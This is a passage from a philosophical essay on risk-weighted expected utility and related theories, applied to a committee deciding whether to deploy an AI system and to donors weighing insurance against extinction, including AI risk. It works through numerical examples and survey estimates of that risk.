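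She concedes that a defender of REU who accepts sophisticated choice can't also hold that rational requirements apply to a person's conduct over time. Resolute choice, on the other hand, would require Daniel to vote after a pass against the option he then prefers, and several philosophers doubt that this can be rational. Resolute choice may be especially hard for a committee, since its membership changes and the new members never made the plan. This objection is more damaging than an appeal to the sure-thing principle alone, because even people who share Daniel's caution might be embarrassed to refuse a free safety test.

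### Redescribing the outcomes

Another response is to accept the preferences but deny that they conflict with expected utility theory. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million may be worse than winning nothing in a gamble that was unlikely to pay off anyway, because of the regret. If these are two different outcomes, they can have different utilities, and the Allais choices no longer contradict the theory.

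Buchak worries that if we may divide outcomes as finely as we like and assign them any utilities we like, we can describe almost anyone as maximising expected utility, whatever probabilities we attribute to them. She argued in her book that if we prevent this by limiting how we may redescribe outcomes, we can no longer assign utilities consistently.

Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that expected utility theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. His method treats an outcome together with the act that produced it as a new outcome. The new outcome's utility is the old utility, multiplied by the weight it gets under REU and divided by its probability. The beach trip, with r(p) = p², shows how this works:

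| | Cold | Warm | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Weight under REU | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Utility | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Redescribed utility | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

The expected value of the redescribed utilities is (0.2 × 3.6) + (0.4 × 3.6) + (0.4 × 2.4) = 3.12, which equals the trip's REU. Buchak had thought that no such method could be consistent, because two outcomes with the same utility can be ranked in either order, and their weights would depend on the order chosen. Pettigrew solved this problem by grouping such outcomes together, and Buchak accepts his solution.

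Her remaining objection is that the new numbers don't correspond to anything the person cares about. In the table, a hot day is now worse than a cold one. The ranking also depends on where we put the zero. Subtracting 2 from every original utility changes none of the person's preferences between acts, but the redescribed utilities become 0, 1.2 and 1.6, and the hot day is best again. Buchak concludes that the redescribed utility muddles two attitudes that are easier to understand separately.

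Pettigrew also argues from accuracy. Suppose one bet pays 100 if a fair coin lands heads and another pays 100 if it lands tails. Ruth values each bet at 50 and Daniel values each at 25. One bet will pay 100 and the other 0. If we measure inaccuracy by adding up the squared errors, Ruth's total is 5,000 and Daniel's is 6,250, however the coin lands. Buchak replies that Daniel is ranking the bets as ways of getting what he wants, not predicting what they will pay, and that he has reason to mind an error about a bad result more than an equal error about a good one. But she grants that people who follow REU can't see themselves as estimating the value of their acts in the ordinary sense.

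The redescription dispute matters less to the committee than it may seem, because if Pettigrew's method succeeds, Daniel's vote is also rational under expected utility theory.

### Simplifying decisions

Real decisions have too many possible outcomes to consider one by one. Ruth can replace a group of outcomes with their average. Briggs objects that people who follow REU cannot do this.

Thoma and Weisberg (2017) give an example in *Risk writ large* with r(p) = p². An act has three equally likely outcomes, with utilities 0, 1 and 2, and its REU is 5/9. An even chance of 0 or 1 is worth 1/4 on its own. But replacing the two worse outcomes with 1/4 lowers the act's REU to 4/9.

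Buchak shows that the loss is only partial. Daniel can still group outcomes, provided that no outcome outside the group ranks between them. In the example, the correct replacement for the two worse outcomes is 3/8 however good the best outcome is, as long as the best outcome's probability stays at one third. Daniel's mistake would be to value the group as if it were the whole gamble.

Daniel can therefore consider the catastrophes separately from the good futures if every catastrophe is worse than every good future. He can't separately value "the system is built in America" and "the system is built in China", because each could turn out well or badly. Buchak suggests that this restriction may even direct people's attention to the right distinctions. That seems optimistic, since policymakers often need to ask what would follow if one country built the system first. The restriction makes the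 theory awkward to use, but that doesn't show the theory is wrong.

### Many gambles taken together

The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. In *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, Thoma (2019) uses the story to argue that REU may offer no real alternative to expected utility.

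At first, REU seems to explain the colleague well. Suppose that every dollar is worth the same to him and r(p) = p². The values per bet are then as follows:

| Number of bets | REU of the whole series | REU per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$25 | −$25 |
| 2 | −$12.50 | −$6.25 |
| 3 | $9.38 | $3.13 |
| 100 | about $4,150 | about $41.50 |

The expected value is $50 per bet regardless of the number of bets, and the REU per bet approaches $50 as the series gets longer. This happens because wins and losses increasingly offset each other, so the risk shrinks relative to the size of the series.

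But everyone faces a long series of risky choices, about how to travel, where to eat and what to do with their savings. Thoma argues that a resolute person should plan for all of them together. If he does, he should accept nearly every small gamble that an expected utility maximiser would. That includes the one Samuelson's colleague refused, even though REU was meant to vindicate his refusal.

Someone could reply that a person is free to take his choices one at a time, but Thoma answers that the theory would then give him very little guidance. Suppose he can cycle to work, which is reliable, or take the train, which may be late or early, with the same utilities as in Samuelson's bet. He should cycle on both days if he considers two days at a time, but take the train every day if he considers three. His risk function is the same in both cases, so it no longer describes a steady attitude to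 risk.

Thoma and Weisberg make a related argument that doesn't depend on a series of gambles. In the Allais choices, someone who takes the certain $1 million still faces uncertainty about health, family and luck. They add a bell-shaped uncertainty about the rest of life to every prize, with a standard deviation one-fifth as large as the utility of the million. With r(p) = p², the "sure" million is then worth 0.887 and the gamble 0.900, so the person takes the gamble in both Allais choices, as an expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would. They tried powers of p from 1 to 10 and found none that produced the usual answers. With half as much uncertainty, powers from 2.05 to just under 2.9 produced them, but they think nobody could be that confident about how life will go. They acknowledge that risk functions of other shapes might do better.

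### Whether extinction escapes

Samuelson's bets offset each other because a win can make up for a loss. After extinction there are no further rounds in which to recover the loss. Repetition makes this kind of risk worse. Ten independent decisions, each with a 1% chance of causing extinction, together carry a chance of nearly 10%, which amounts to the committee's gamble.

Risk aversion can also still affect high-stakes choices when a person faces many other gambles. In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson proves that when two options differ in expected value, REU with a continuous risk function will favor the one with the higher expected value if the person faces enough other risky decisions. But however many she faces, REU can still favor the option with the lower expected value if the stakes are high enough. Wilkinson's examples of such high-stakes decisions include Harry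 Truman's decision to use nuclear weapons. A choice that risks extinction seems to be another, and Thoma's own conclusion covers only gambles with small stakes.

Even low-stakes gambles can take a long time to average out. In one of Wilkinson's cases, a donor can cure one person of blindness for certain or take a 1% chance of curing 101. The gamble has a slightly higher expected value. With r(p) = p², the donor would have to face the choice about 320,000 times before repeating the gamble beat repeating the sure cure. (Wilkinson gives the number as 11, but the REU of eleven gambles is only about 1.1 cures, against 11 for the safe option.)

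The argument from background uncertainty is harder to escape because it applies to a single choice. To test it on the committee, suppose that everything else about the future adds a bell-shaped uncertainty to both options. With r(p) = p², the REU of an option equals the average result of drawing from it twice and keeping the worse draw. If the standard deviation of the added uncertainty is 20 points, holding back is worth 73.7 to Daniel and proceeding is worth 71.7, so he still votes to hold back. He changes his vote only when the standard deviation reaches about 41 points, or two-fifths of the distance between catastrophe and a very good future.

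It is unclear whether the uncertainty is that large. A future without this catastrophe could still go well or badly for many other reasons. So the fact that extinction happens only once answers Thoma's argument about repeated gambles but doesn't fully answer the one she makes with Weisberg.

### Rabin's calibration result

If people ought to accept most small bets, one of the main motives for leaving expected utility theory weakens. Rabin's theorem starts from someone who would refuse such a bet, a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110, at any level of wealth.

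The reasoning is roughly as follows. If only diminishing marginal utility explains her refusal, the next $110 must be worth no more to her than the last $100. Since each dollar is worth no more than the one before, the last dollar of that $110 is worth at most 10/11 as much as the first dollar of that $100. These two dollars are $210 apart, so the value of a dollar must fall by at least one-eleventh for every $210 she gains. When she is $10,000 richer, an extra dollar is worth at most about 1% of what it is worth now. An unlimited fortune could add no more utility than 210 × 11 = 2,310 dollars at their present value, so she must refuse to risk $2,310 on a coin flip for any prize. Rabin's more exact calculation lowers this figure to $1,000.

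REU avoids the absurdity because it can explain the refusal with the risk function while treating each extra dollar as worth almost the same. With r(p) = p² and every dollar worth the same, a person would refuse the small bet but would risk $1,000 for any gain above $3,000.

Armendt thinks the theorem is less troubling for expected utility theory than it first appears. It is a serious problem for an economist who wants one utility curve to describe many people with different amounts of wealth. But for a single person at a single time, the theorem applies only if she now judges that she should refuse the bet even if she were much richer. Armendt says that he would take the bet if he had another $100,000, so the theorem doesn't apply to him. Rabin showed that refusing a small bet over even a limited range of wealth can imply implausible refusals of larger ones. Someone who refuses a coin-flip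 between losing $100 and gaining $105 whenever she has less than $350,000 must, when she has $340,000, refuse to risk $4,000 for a gain of $635,670. But Armendt expects that a range this wide would include some levels of wealth at which she would accept the small bet.

### Weighted-linear utility

Armendt also questions why one risk function should govern every decision a person makes. He compares a gamble between gaining and losing 10 units of utility with a gamble between gaining and losing a billion, where the loss is something like death by torture. If the odds are the same, REU requires the same weights in both. He asks whether it would be irrational to be more cautious about the second.

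Williamson and Bottomley (2024), in *Rational risk-aversion*, raise the same complaint, that neither expected utility nor REU lets a person's attitude to risk depend on the stakes. They also object that REU violates Betweenness, the principle that someone who is indifferent between two options should value a random choice between them the same as either one. Daniel values proceeding at 81, so he is indifferent between proceeding and a guaranteed 81. A coin flip between the two gives him a 5% chance of 0, a 50% chance of 81 and a 45% chance of 100. Its REU is (0.95² × 81) + (0.45² × 19) = 76.95, so he would give up about 4 points to avoid the coin flip.

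Their proposal is weighted-linear utility, which attaches a weight w(x) to each outcome x itself. The value of an act A is

WLU(A) = Σ P(x) × w(x) × U(x) ÷ Σ P(x) × w(x)

where P(x) is the probability of x if the person does A. If every weight is the same, the formula reduces to expected utility. A cautious person gives worse outcomes larger weights.

Suppose Daniel gives catastrophe a weight of 2 and everything else a weight of 1. Proceeding is then worth (0.9 × 100) ÷ (0.9 + 0.2) = 81.8, which is less than 85, so he still votes to hold back. But a coin-flip between proceeding and a guaranteed 81.8 is also worth 81.8, because the average of two equal values is that value, whatever the weights. He can also treat small bets almost as Ruth does, since the outcomes of a small bet are close together and may have nearly equal weights.

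The change also solves Daniel's problem with the safety test. With these weights, he would value proceeding at 86.9 after a pass and, as before, hold back after a fail. Running the test and then voting as he prefers is worth 86.0 to him beforehand, so he is glad to run it. This follows from Betweenness, because the plan is a coin flip between something worth 86.9 and something worth 85, so its value must lie between them.

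Weighted-linear utility still allows violations of the sure-thing principle. If $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, a weight of 11 on $0 and 1 on the other prizes gives the usual answers to both Allais choices. But someone with those weights who has chosen the 10% chance of $5 million would want to switch to the $1 million on learning that the winning ticket was one of the last eleven, so she would have a reason to avoid that information. The difficulty about choice over time remains under this theory, but it arises in different cases.

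### Permission and requirement

Much of the dispute is about whether part of a gamble has a value of its own. People who think it must will see Daniel's refusal of the free test as proof that something is wrong with his preferences. Others will accept the refusal, or insist on resolute choice, as a consequence of caring about the gamble as a whole. Both sides accept the rule against choosing an act that does worse in every state, so that rule can't settle the matter. Pettigrew later argued that REU gives unacceptable advice about extinction, which is an objection to what the theory recommends and would have force even if the theory were consistent.

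Briggs suggests a compromise that Buchak doesn't endorse. There may be no single ideal of rationality, only different levels of idealisation that suit different circumstances. REU could then supplement expected utility theory without replacing it. A perfectly unified agent might have to satisfy the sure-thing principle, while an ordinary person who violates it would fall short of that ideal without making a mistake we should ask her to correct.

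If Buchak is right, Daniel's and Ruth's votes are both permitted. Her theory doesn't specify which risk function either of them should have, and it allows someone to be far more cautious than Daniel or far bolder than Ruth. The committee could accept her theory and still disagree about whether to proceed.

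## Preventing extinction as insurance

By voting to hold back, Daniel in effect buys insurance. He gives up 15 points if the AI system would have turned out well, but avoids losing 85 if it would have caused a catastrophe. As with most insurance, he does worse on average. If this choice is rational, the same attitude to risk should affect how much people will spend on preventing extinction.

Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, works out how. She considers three kinds of programme that a donor could support:

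- A steady increase programme makes the world slightly better whatever else happens. Her example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides insecticidal nets.
- Existential insurance lowers the small probability of a massively bad event, or makes the event less bad if it comes. Campaigns against nuclear weapons and precautions against pandemics are examples.
- An existential lottery ticket raises the small probability of a massively good event, such as colonising Mars or extending human lives indefinitely.

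Her argument has four premises:

1. The donor's only aim is to do good, so utility measures how good the world is.
2. The three programmes have the same expected utility, and no outcome is infinitely good or bad.
3. The donor is strictly risk-avoidant.
4. Insurance adds its utility where things would otherwise go worst, the lottery ticket adds its utility where things already go fairly well, and the steady programme spreads its utility over the cases in between.

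It follows that the donor should prefer insurance to the steady programme, and the steady programme to the lottery ticket.

### The three programmes in numbers

Buchak assigns a utility of −100 to the bad event, 100 to the good event, and 0 to the neutral case, in which neither happens. Insurance moves a probability of 0.01 from the bad event to the neutral case, and the lottery ticket moves 0.01 from the neutral case to the good event. The steady programme adds just over 1 unit of utility in the neutral case and nothing in the other two. Buchak does not specify the events' probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that the bad and good events each have a probability of 0.05 and that r(p) = p².

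The status quo then has an REU of −100 + (0.95² × 100) + (0.05² × 100) = −9.50. With insurance, the chance of avoiding the bad event rises to 0.96, and the REU is −100 + (0.96² × 100) + (0.05² × 100) = −7.59.

| | Bad event | Neutral case | Good event | EU | REU | Gain in REU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0 | −9.50 | |
| Insurance | 4% | 91% | 5% | 1 | −7.59 | 1.91 |
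| Steady increase | 5% | 90%, now worth 1.11 | 5% | 1 | −8.50 | 1.00 |
| Lottery ticket | 5% | 89% | 6% | 1 | −9.39 | 0.11 |

An expected utility maximiser would be indifferent between the three programmes. Someone with Daniel's risk function would value insurance almost twice as highly as the steady programme and more than seventeen times as highly as the lottery ticket.

Treating the status quo as a lottery of 100 equally likely tickets, numbered from worst to best, shows where the difference comes from. Tickets 1–5 bring the bad event, tickets 6–95 the neutral case and tickets 96–100 the good event. Insurance adds 100 points to ticket 5. The lottery programme adds 100 points to ticket 95. The steady programme divides 100 points evenly among tickets 6–95. With r(p) = p², the weight is 0.96² − 0.95² = 0.0191 for ticket 5, 0.06² − 0.05² = 0.0011 for ticket 95, and 0.01 on average for tickets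 6–95.

The ranking holds for any strictly convex risk function, not just squaring. Such a function gets steeper as p approaches 1, so each ticket gets more weight than the next one up. Among tickets 5 to 95, ticket 5 therefore gets the most weight and ticket 95 the least. Buchak proves the same result with mean-preserving spreads, which push outcomes further apart without changing their average. The steady programme is a spread of insurance, and the lottery ticket is a spread of the steady programme. Anyone who dislikes all such spreads in utility will rank the programmes this way, even if she doesn't follow REU.

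A strictly risk-inclined person will reverse the order, so both of them rank the steady programme second. Buchak finds this surprising, because people often think of caution as a reason to choose the charity that is sure to achieve something.

The proof requires r to be convex everywhere, and the average curve that Imai and colleagues found in experiments is not. With their averages in the same formula, insurance is worth about 1.59, the lottery ticket 1.42 and the steady programme 0.85. A typical person in those experiments would apparently prefer both the insurance and the lottery ticket to the steady programme.

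### How large the boost is

Real programmes rarely do equal amounts of good on average, so a risk-avoidant donor can use the argument to adjust how she compares them. In the example, a steady programme has to do 1.91 times as much good on average as the insurance for her to choose it. The size of this adjustment depends on her risk function and on how likely extinction already is. The table gives the value of cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point, compared with a benefit of 1 that arrives in every state. The third column uses the function constructed earlier to be nearly straight except close to certainty.

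| Risk before the cut | r(p) = p² | r(p) = 0.9p + 0.1p¹⁰⁰ | Upper limit for any convex r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.99 | 7.24 | 100 |
| 5% | 1.91 | 1.01 | 20 |
| 10% | 1.81 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.01 | 0.90 | 2 |
| 90% | 0.21 | 0.90 | 1.1 |

With r(p) = p², the boost never reaches a factor of two, because the slope of p² is never more than 2. Other functions can give a larger boost, up to the limits in the last column. At a risk of 5%, for example, tickets 1–5 together can have at most all of the weight. Ticket 5 has the least weight of the five, so it gets at most a fifth of the total, which is 20 times its probability. The third column also shows that a person can give a rare disaster seven times its expected-utility weight and still have almost no boost left once the risk reaches 5%.

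A factor of two is small compared with other disagreements about extinction, such as whether to count people who would otherwise live in the future. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent examined claims that a particle collider was safe because its chance of destroying the Earth was below 2 in 100 million. He pointed out that this bound still allows an expected 120 deaths. He calculated that established policy on radiation hazards would imply a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, and allowing for both risk aversion and future lives could justify a limit many orders of magnitude stricter. Risk-avoidance of Daniel's kind would only roughly halve the acceptable probability, so nearly all the rest of that reduction would have to come from counting future lives or from a much steeper risk function.

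### When catastrophe already seems likely

The boost becomes a discount when the risk is high. With r(p) = p², cutting an extinction risk of q by one percentage point is worth 2(1 − q) + 0.01 times its expected-utility value, and this multiplier falls below 1 once q is above about 50%. This matters because some of the people most worried about AI think extinction is the most likely outcome. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reports that Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is one of them.

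If the risk of extinction is 90%, then out of 100 equally likely cases ranked from worst to best, the first 90 end in extinction. A small reduction in risk improves case 90, and a risk-averse person gives that improvement little weight because only ten cases are better. In a 2019 lecture for the Global Priorities Institute, Buchak described a lottery ticket as something that raises the small chance of a good event when a much worse one is close to certain. By that description, a safety project with a slight effect is insurance for someone who puts the risk at 5% and a lottery ticket for someone who puts it at 90%.

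Buchak's ranking holds even here, but only because she assumes that the steady programme produces no benefit if the bad event happens. If the bad event has a probability of 90% and the good event still has 5%, that programme is worth 0.15, less than the 0.21 for insurance. But malaria nets help people now, whether or not extinction follows. A benefit of 1 in every state is worth the full 1, so Daniel would choose it over the insurance if he thought extinction 90% likely. Buchak notes a similar exception for someone who follows maximin and reasons, "If we might die in a nuclear war, at least we'll all be healthier!" She attributes it to very extreme risk-avoidance, but moderate risk-avoidance has the same effect when extinction is likely enough.

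None of this means that a risk-avoidant pessimist should give up on safety. She may think that much larger cuts are possible, and for her the later points of a cut are worth more than the earlier ones:

| Change in extinction risk | Gain in EU | Gain in REU, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 50% | 40 | 24 |
| 50% to 10% | 40 | 56 |
| 90% to 10% | 80 | 80 |

Compared with an expected utility maximiser who holds the same beliefs, she should care less about a measure that lowers the risk to even odds and more about one that eliminates the remaining risk. Her case for acting on AI rests mainly on how likely she thinks disaster is. Risk-avoidance may weaken the case for modest measures, which is probably not what most people expect.

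### Adding ambiguity

So far the donor has known exactly what her money would do. Nobody knows this about work on AI safety. To represent such a donor, Buchak gives her a set of probabilities instead of a single one and uses a rule called α-maximin:

value of A = (1 − α) × (lowest EU of A) + α × (highest EU of A)

The lowest and highest EU are A's lowest and highest across all the probabilities in the set. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the best case. A person is ambiguity-averse if α is below 0.5 and ambiguity-seeking if it is above 0.5. To include an attitude to risk as well, we replace EU with REU.

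Suppose insurance might cut the risk of extinction by anything from 0 to 0.02, with α = 0.25. If the risk starts at 0.05, the best case is worth (0.97² − 0.95²) × 100 = 3.84 and the worst is worth nothing. The insurance is worth 0.25 × 3.84 = 0.96, about half of what it was worth when the cut was certain to be 0.01. This is slightly less than the steady programme, which is worth 1.00. A lottery ticket with the same range is worth only 0.06.

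Insurance and nets are close in value. With α at 0.27, insurance would again be worth more than nets, and if the possible cut ran from 0.005 to 0.015, insurance would be worth 1.43 even with α at 0.25. Buchak's general result is that a person who is both risk-avoidant and ambiguity-averse will rank the lottery ticket last, while the order of insurance and nets depends on which attitude is stronger. Ambiguity aversion alone doesn't distinguish insurance from lottery tickets. In this example, an ambiguity-averse but risk-neutral person would value both at 0.5.

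In her Global Priorities Institute lecture, Buchak tentatively argued for ambiguity neutrality in moral decisions, on the grounds that ambiguity is a feature of our beliefs, not something in the world that we should guard against. With α = 0.5, the insurance is worth 1.92.

### The spread of estimates of AI risk

Published estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. Across three versions of the question, about half of the researchers gave at least 10% and about a quarter gave at least 25%. Only a tenth of those invited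 replied, and the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies.

Individuals differ even more. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. By contrast, Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks people exaggerate the danger of an AI takeover, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026).

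Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a public event at Harvard gave an average of 50.5% before the discussion began, though people who attend such an event are not a random sample. Language models gave the narrowest spread of estimates. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 of them. Their median was also 10%, and nine-tenths of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Since the models learned from much of the same writing, their agreement is weak evidence that anyone knows the true figure.

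Some of this variation comes from people answering different questions. Hubinger was talking about extinction within ten years, whereas the AI Impacts question has no time limit and includes outcomes that people survive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that a probability of extinction means little without its time span and assumptions.

Disagreement between people also doesn't prove that any one of them is unsure, since Irving and LeCun might each have a precise number in mind. Ambiguity arises when someone looks at all these figures and can't settle on one. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a Swedish newspaper's survey of 50 Nordic experts. Three mathematicians put the risk at 60–80%, others thought it low, and a third group said that too little is known to give an estimate. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI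 Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls 10% within a decade a not unreasonable estimate but adds that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

The ambiguity in the surveys can make insurance more attractive to someone averse to ambiguity, although ambiguity counted against insurance in Buchak's example. Her example concerned how well the programme works, while the surveys concern how large the risk is. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is somewhere between 1% and 25% and that a safety measure would remove a tenth of it, whatever it is. With r(p) = p², the measure is worth 3.81 if the risk is 25% and 0.20 if it is 1%. The measure helps most when the risk is highest, and a person with α = 0.25 gives more weight to that case, so she values the measure at 2.91, compared with 2.01 for someone who is neutral about ambiguity.

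Now suppose the measure might remove anywhere from none to a fifth of the risk. The worst case is a 25% risk and a useless measure, and the best is a 1% risk that falls to 0.8%. With α = 0.25, the value drops to 0.10. This result reflects the rule as much as it reflects safety work, because the rule uses only the two extreme cases. The measure does nothing in the worst case, and there is hardly any risk to remove in the best. The rule leaves out the possibility that the risk is high and the measure works. Buchak says she uses α-maximin because philosophers know it well, not because she prefers it.

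An ambiguity-averse donor most needs evidence about how well safety measures work, which the surveys don't measure directly. The closest is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 272 experts judged 24 risks from AI. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continues as usual, but only five if practical safeguards are in place. The experts evidently think that safeguards would help, but a catastrophe in that study could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so it provides little evidence about extinction.

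### Insurance and lottery tickets in AI policy

Many proposals for AI safety are insurance in Buchak's sense, at least for someone who thinks the risk is fairly small. Research into keeping AI systems under human control is one example. So is testing before release. TVW reports that American developers already voluntarily let intelligence agencies screen their most advanced models. Slowing development may be insurance too, if researchers use the extra time to make the systems safer. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports a poll of 103 AI researchers in which nearly 40% wanted the most powerful models to advance more slowly and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt.

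Insurance can also reduce the harm from a disaster that it fails to prevent. For example, a reliable way to switch AI systems off might make a loss of control temporary rather than permanent. But insurance against extinction has to work before extinction happens.

The purest lottery tickets are projects that advance AI for the sake of an improbable and magnificent result, such as ending ageing or settling other galaxies. But a project is a lottery ticket only if the result it aims for is improbable. Ruth and Daniel give the very good future a 90% chance, so making it more likely by making catastrophe less likely would be insurance for them.

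Accelerating AI is harder to classify because it could have several effects at once. If AI is fairly sure to produce better medicines, those would be a steady increase. If AI also helped to stop pandemics or other threats to human survival, accelerating it would be insurance against those threats. Acceleration might also raise the chance of a magnificent future, as a lottery ticket would, and it might raise the chance that AI itself causes extinction, which is the opposite of insurance.

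A risk-avoidant person has to work out how acceleration would change the total risk of extinction, from AI and all other causes, rather than go by whichever of these labels sounds best. Suppose that this total is 5% and that a magnificent future also has a 5% chance. Suppose also that acceleration would add one percentage point of risk from AI, remove some risk from other causes and make the magnificent future one percentage point more likely.

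| Risk removed from other causes | Total extinction risk | Change in EU | Change in REU, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 0 | −1.78 |
| Half a point | 5.5% | +0.50 | −0.84 |
| One and a half points | 4.5% | +1.50 | +1.06 |

In the middle row, Ruth would accelerate and Daniel would not. In the last row both would, because acceleration now lowers the total risk. The magnificent future contributes only 0.11 to each of Daniel's figures. If acceleration removed no other risk, Daniel would accept a one-point rise in the risk of extinction only if that future became almost ten points more likely, while Ruth would need a rise of just over one point.

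Someone who favours faster AI can therefore accept everything Buchak says about risk and still disagree with Daniel, if she thinks AI would prevent more extinction risk than it creates. Whether it would is an empirical question, and timing matters too. A threat that AI could remove fifty years from now is a reason to build it eventually, but not necessarily to hurry.

Extinction gets extra weight in all these calculations only because they place it at −100, the bottom of the scale. If some future with AI would be worse than extinction, that future would be on ticket 1 and extinction would rank higher. A measure that prevented extinction by making the worse future more likely could then leave a risk-avoidant person worse off.

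## Outcomes worse than extinction

A long future of misery could be worse than extinction, and Pettigrew argues that this possibility can lead a risk-averse person to oppose preventing extinction. He offers the argument as a challenge to longtermism, not as advice. Longtermism is the view that our most urgent priorities are to ensure a long future for humanity, and perhaps other sentient beings, and to improve the lives of those who live in it.

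The usual argument for longtermism relies on expected utility. A long future could contain so many people that even a tiny increase in its probability does more good on average than anything we could do for people alive now. Pettigrew grants the moral assumptions that often go with this argument, that we should judge acts by their consequences and that a future's value is the pleasure in it minus the pain. He changes only the decision theory, replacing expected utility with REU.

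### Four futures

Pettigrew imagines a donor who can give a large sum to one of two charities or do nothing. The Happy Future Fund reduces the risk of extinction. The Quiet End Foundation works towards a peaceful and painless end to humanity. There are four ways the future could go:

- In the long happy future, humanity survives for a billion years with about 10 billion people alive at any time, and nearly all of them live with extraordinary pleasure and fulfilment.
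- The middling future is a catch-all for futures that are long but mediocre, or shorter but happier.
- In the third future, humanity goes extinct within a century, after mediocre lives.
- The long miserable future lasts as long as the happy one and has as many people, but most of them live in unremitting pain, perhaps because a small oligarchy has enslaved them.

One unit of utility is a year of life at the highest level of pleasure, so ten billion people living at that level for a billion years gives 10¹⁹ units. Pettigrew assumes that the worst pain is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good.

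| Future | Utility | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

Pettigrew assumes that the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. He takes this optimism from longtermists, who cite the large rise in average well-being over the past thousand years.

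A donation to either charity changes the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000. The probabilities of the other three outcomes grow or shrink in proportion, so the Happy Future Fund makes every kind of survival slightly more likely, including the miserable kind. It adds about 10⁻¹⁰ to the probability of the happy future and 10⁻¹² to the probability of the miserable one. This raises expected utility by about a billion years of extraordinary life. If the same money were certain to save a hundred young children from a fatal illness, it would add only about 7,000 years of ordinary life.

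### The same choice with risk aversion

Suppose the donor has the risk function r(p) = p^1.5. The happy future ranks highest, so its weight is r(10⁻⁵) = (10⁻⁵)^1.5, or about 3.2 × 10⁻⁸. The miserable future ranks lowest, so its weight is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1.5, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The miserable future now has nearly five times the weight of the happy one, although it is a hundred times less likely.

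The table shows what a donation to the Happy Future Fund does under each theory, in millions of units.

| Effect of the donation | Change in EU | Change in REU, r(p) = p^1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Happy future more likely | +1,010 | +4.8 |
| Miserable future more likely | −10 | −15.2 |
| Middling future more likely | +1 | +1.5 |
| Total | +1,001 | −8.9 |

The Quiet End Foundation has the opposite effects. According to REU, the donor should therefore prefer supporting it to doing nothing, and doing nothing to supporting the Happy Future Fund.

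The donation loses value mainly because the donor gives so little weight to the unlikely happy future. Her dread of the miserable future plays only a small part. The weight on the miserable future rises by half, from 10⁻⁷ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, while the weight on the happy future falls to about a three-hundredth of its probability. If she gave the miserable future its extra weight but counted the happy future at its full probability, the donation would still gain almost a billion units. If she instead discounted the happy future and gave the miserable one no extra weight, the donation would lose about 4 million.

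This makes the argument less appealing. Many people would find it sensible to weight a dreadful outcome at one and a half times its probability, but it is much less obviously sensible to treat a 1 in 100,000 chance of a billion wonderful years as though it were 1 in 32 million.

### A rule for comparing the best and worst futures

The calculation reduces to a simple rule. Let b be the probability of the best future and w the probability of the worst. Suppose their utilities are V and −V, with V large enough that we can ignore the other futures. A small cut in the risk of extinction raises b and w by the same small proportion, e.

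With r(p) = pᵏ, the best future's weight is bᵏ. When b grows by the proportion e, this weight grows by about k × e × bᵏ. The worst future's weight is about k × w when w is small, so it grows by about k × e × w. We multiply both changes by V to get the gain and the loss, and k, e and V then cancel out. Preventing extinction therefore wins when

bᵏ > w

An expected utility maximiser has k = 1, so she favours prevention as long as the best future is more likely than the worst. With Pettigrew's probabilities, prevention is the better choice if k is below 1.4, or below about 1.41 if the middling future is included. His donor has k = 1.5, slightly above this limit.

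For each person, the next table gives the highest probability of the worst future at which they would still want to prevent extinction. The last row uses exact slopes, because the approximation is less accurate when w is large.

| Probability of the best future | r(p) = p | r(p) = p^1.5 | r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
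| 10% | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| 30% | 30% | 18% | 10% |

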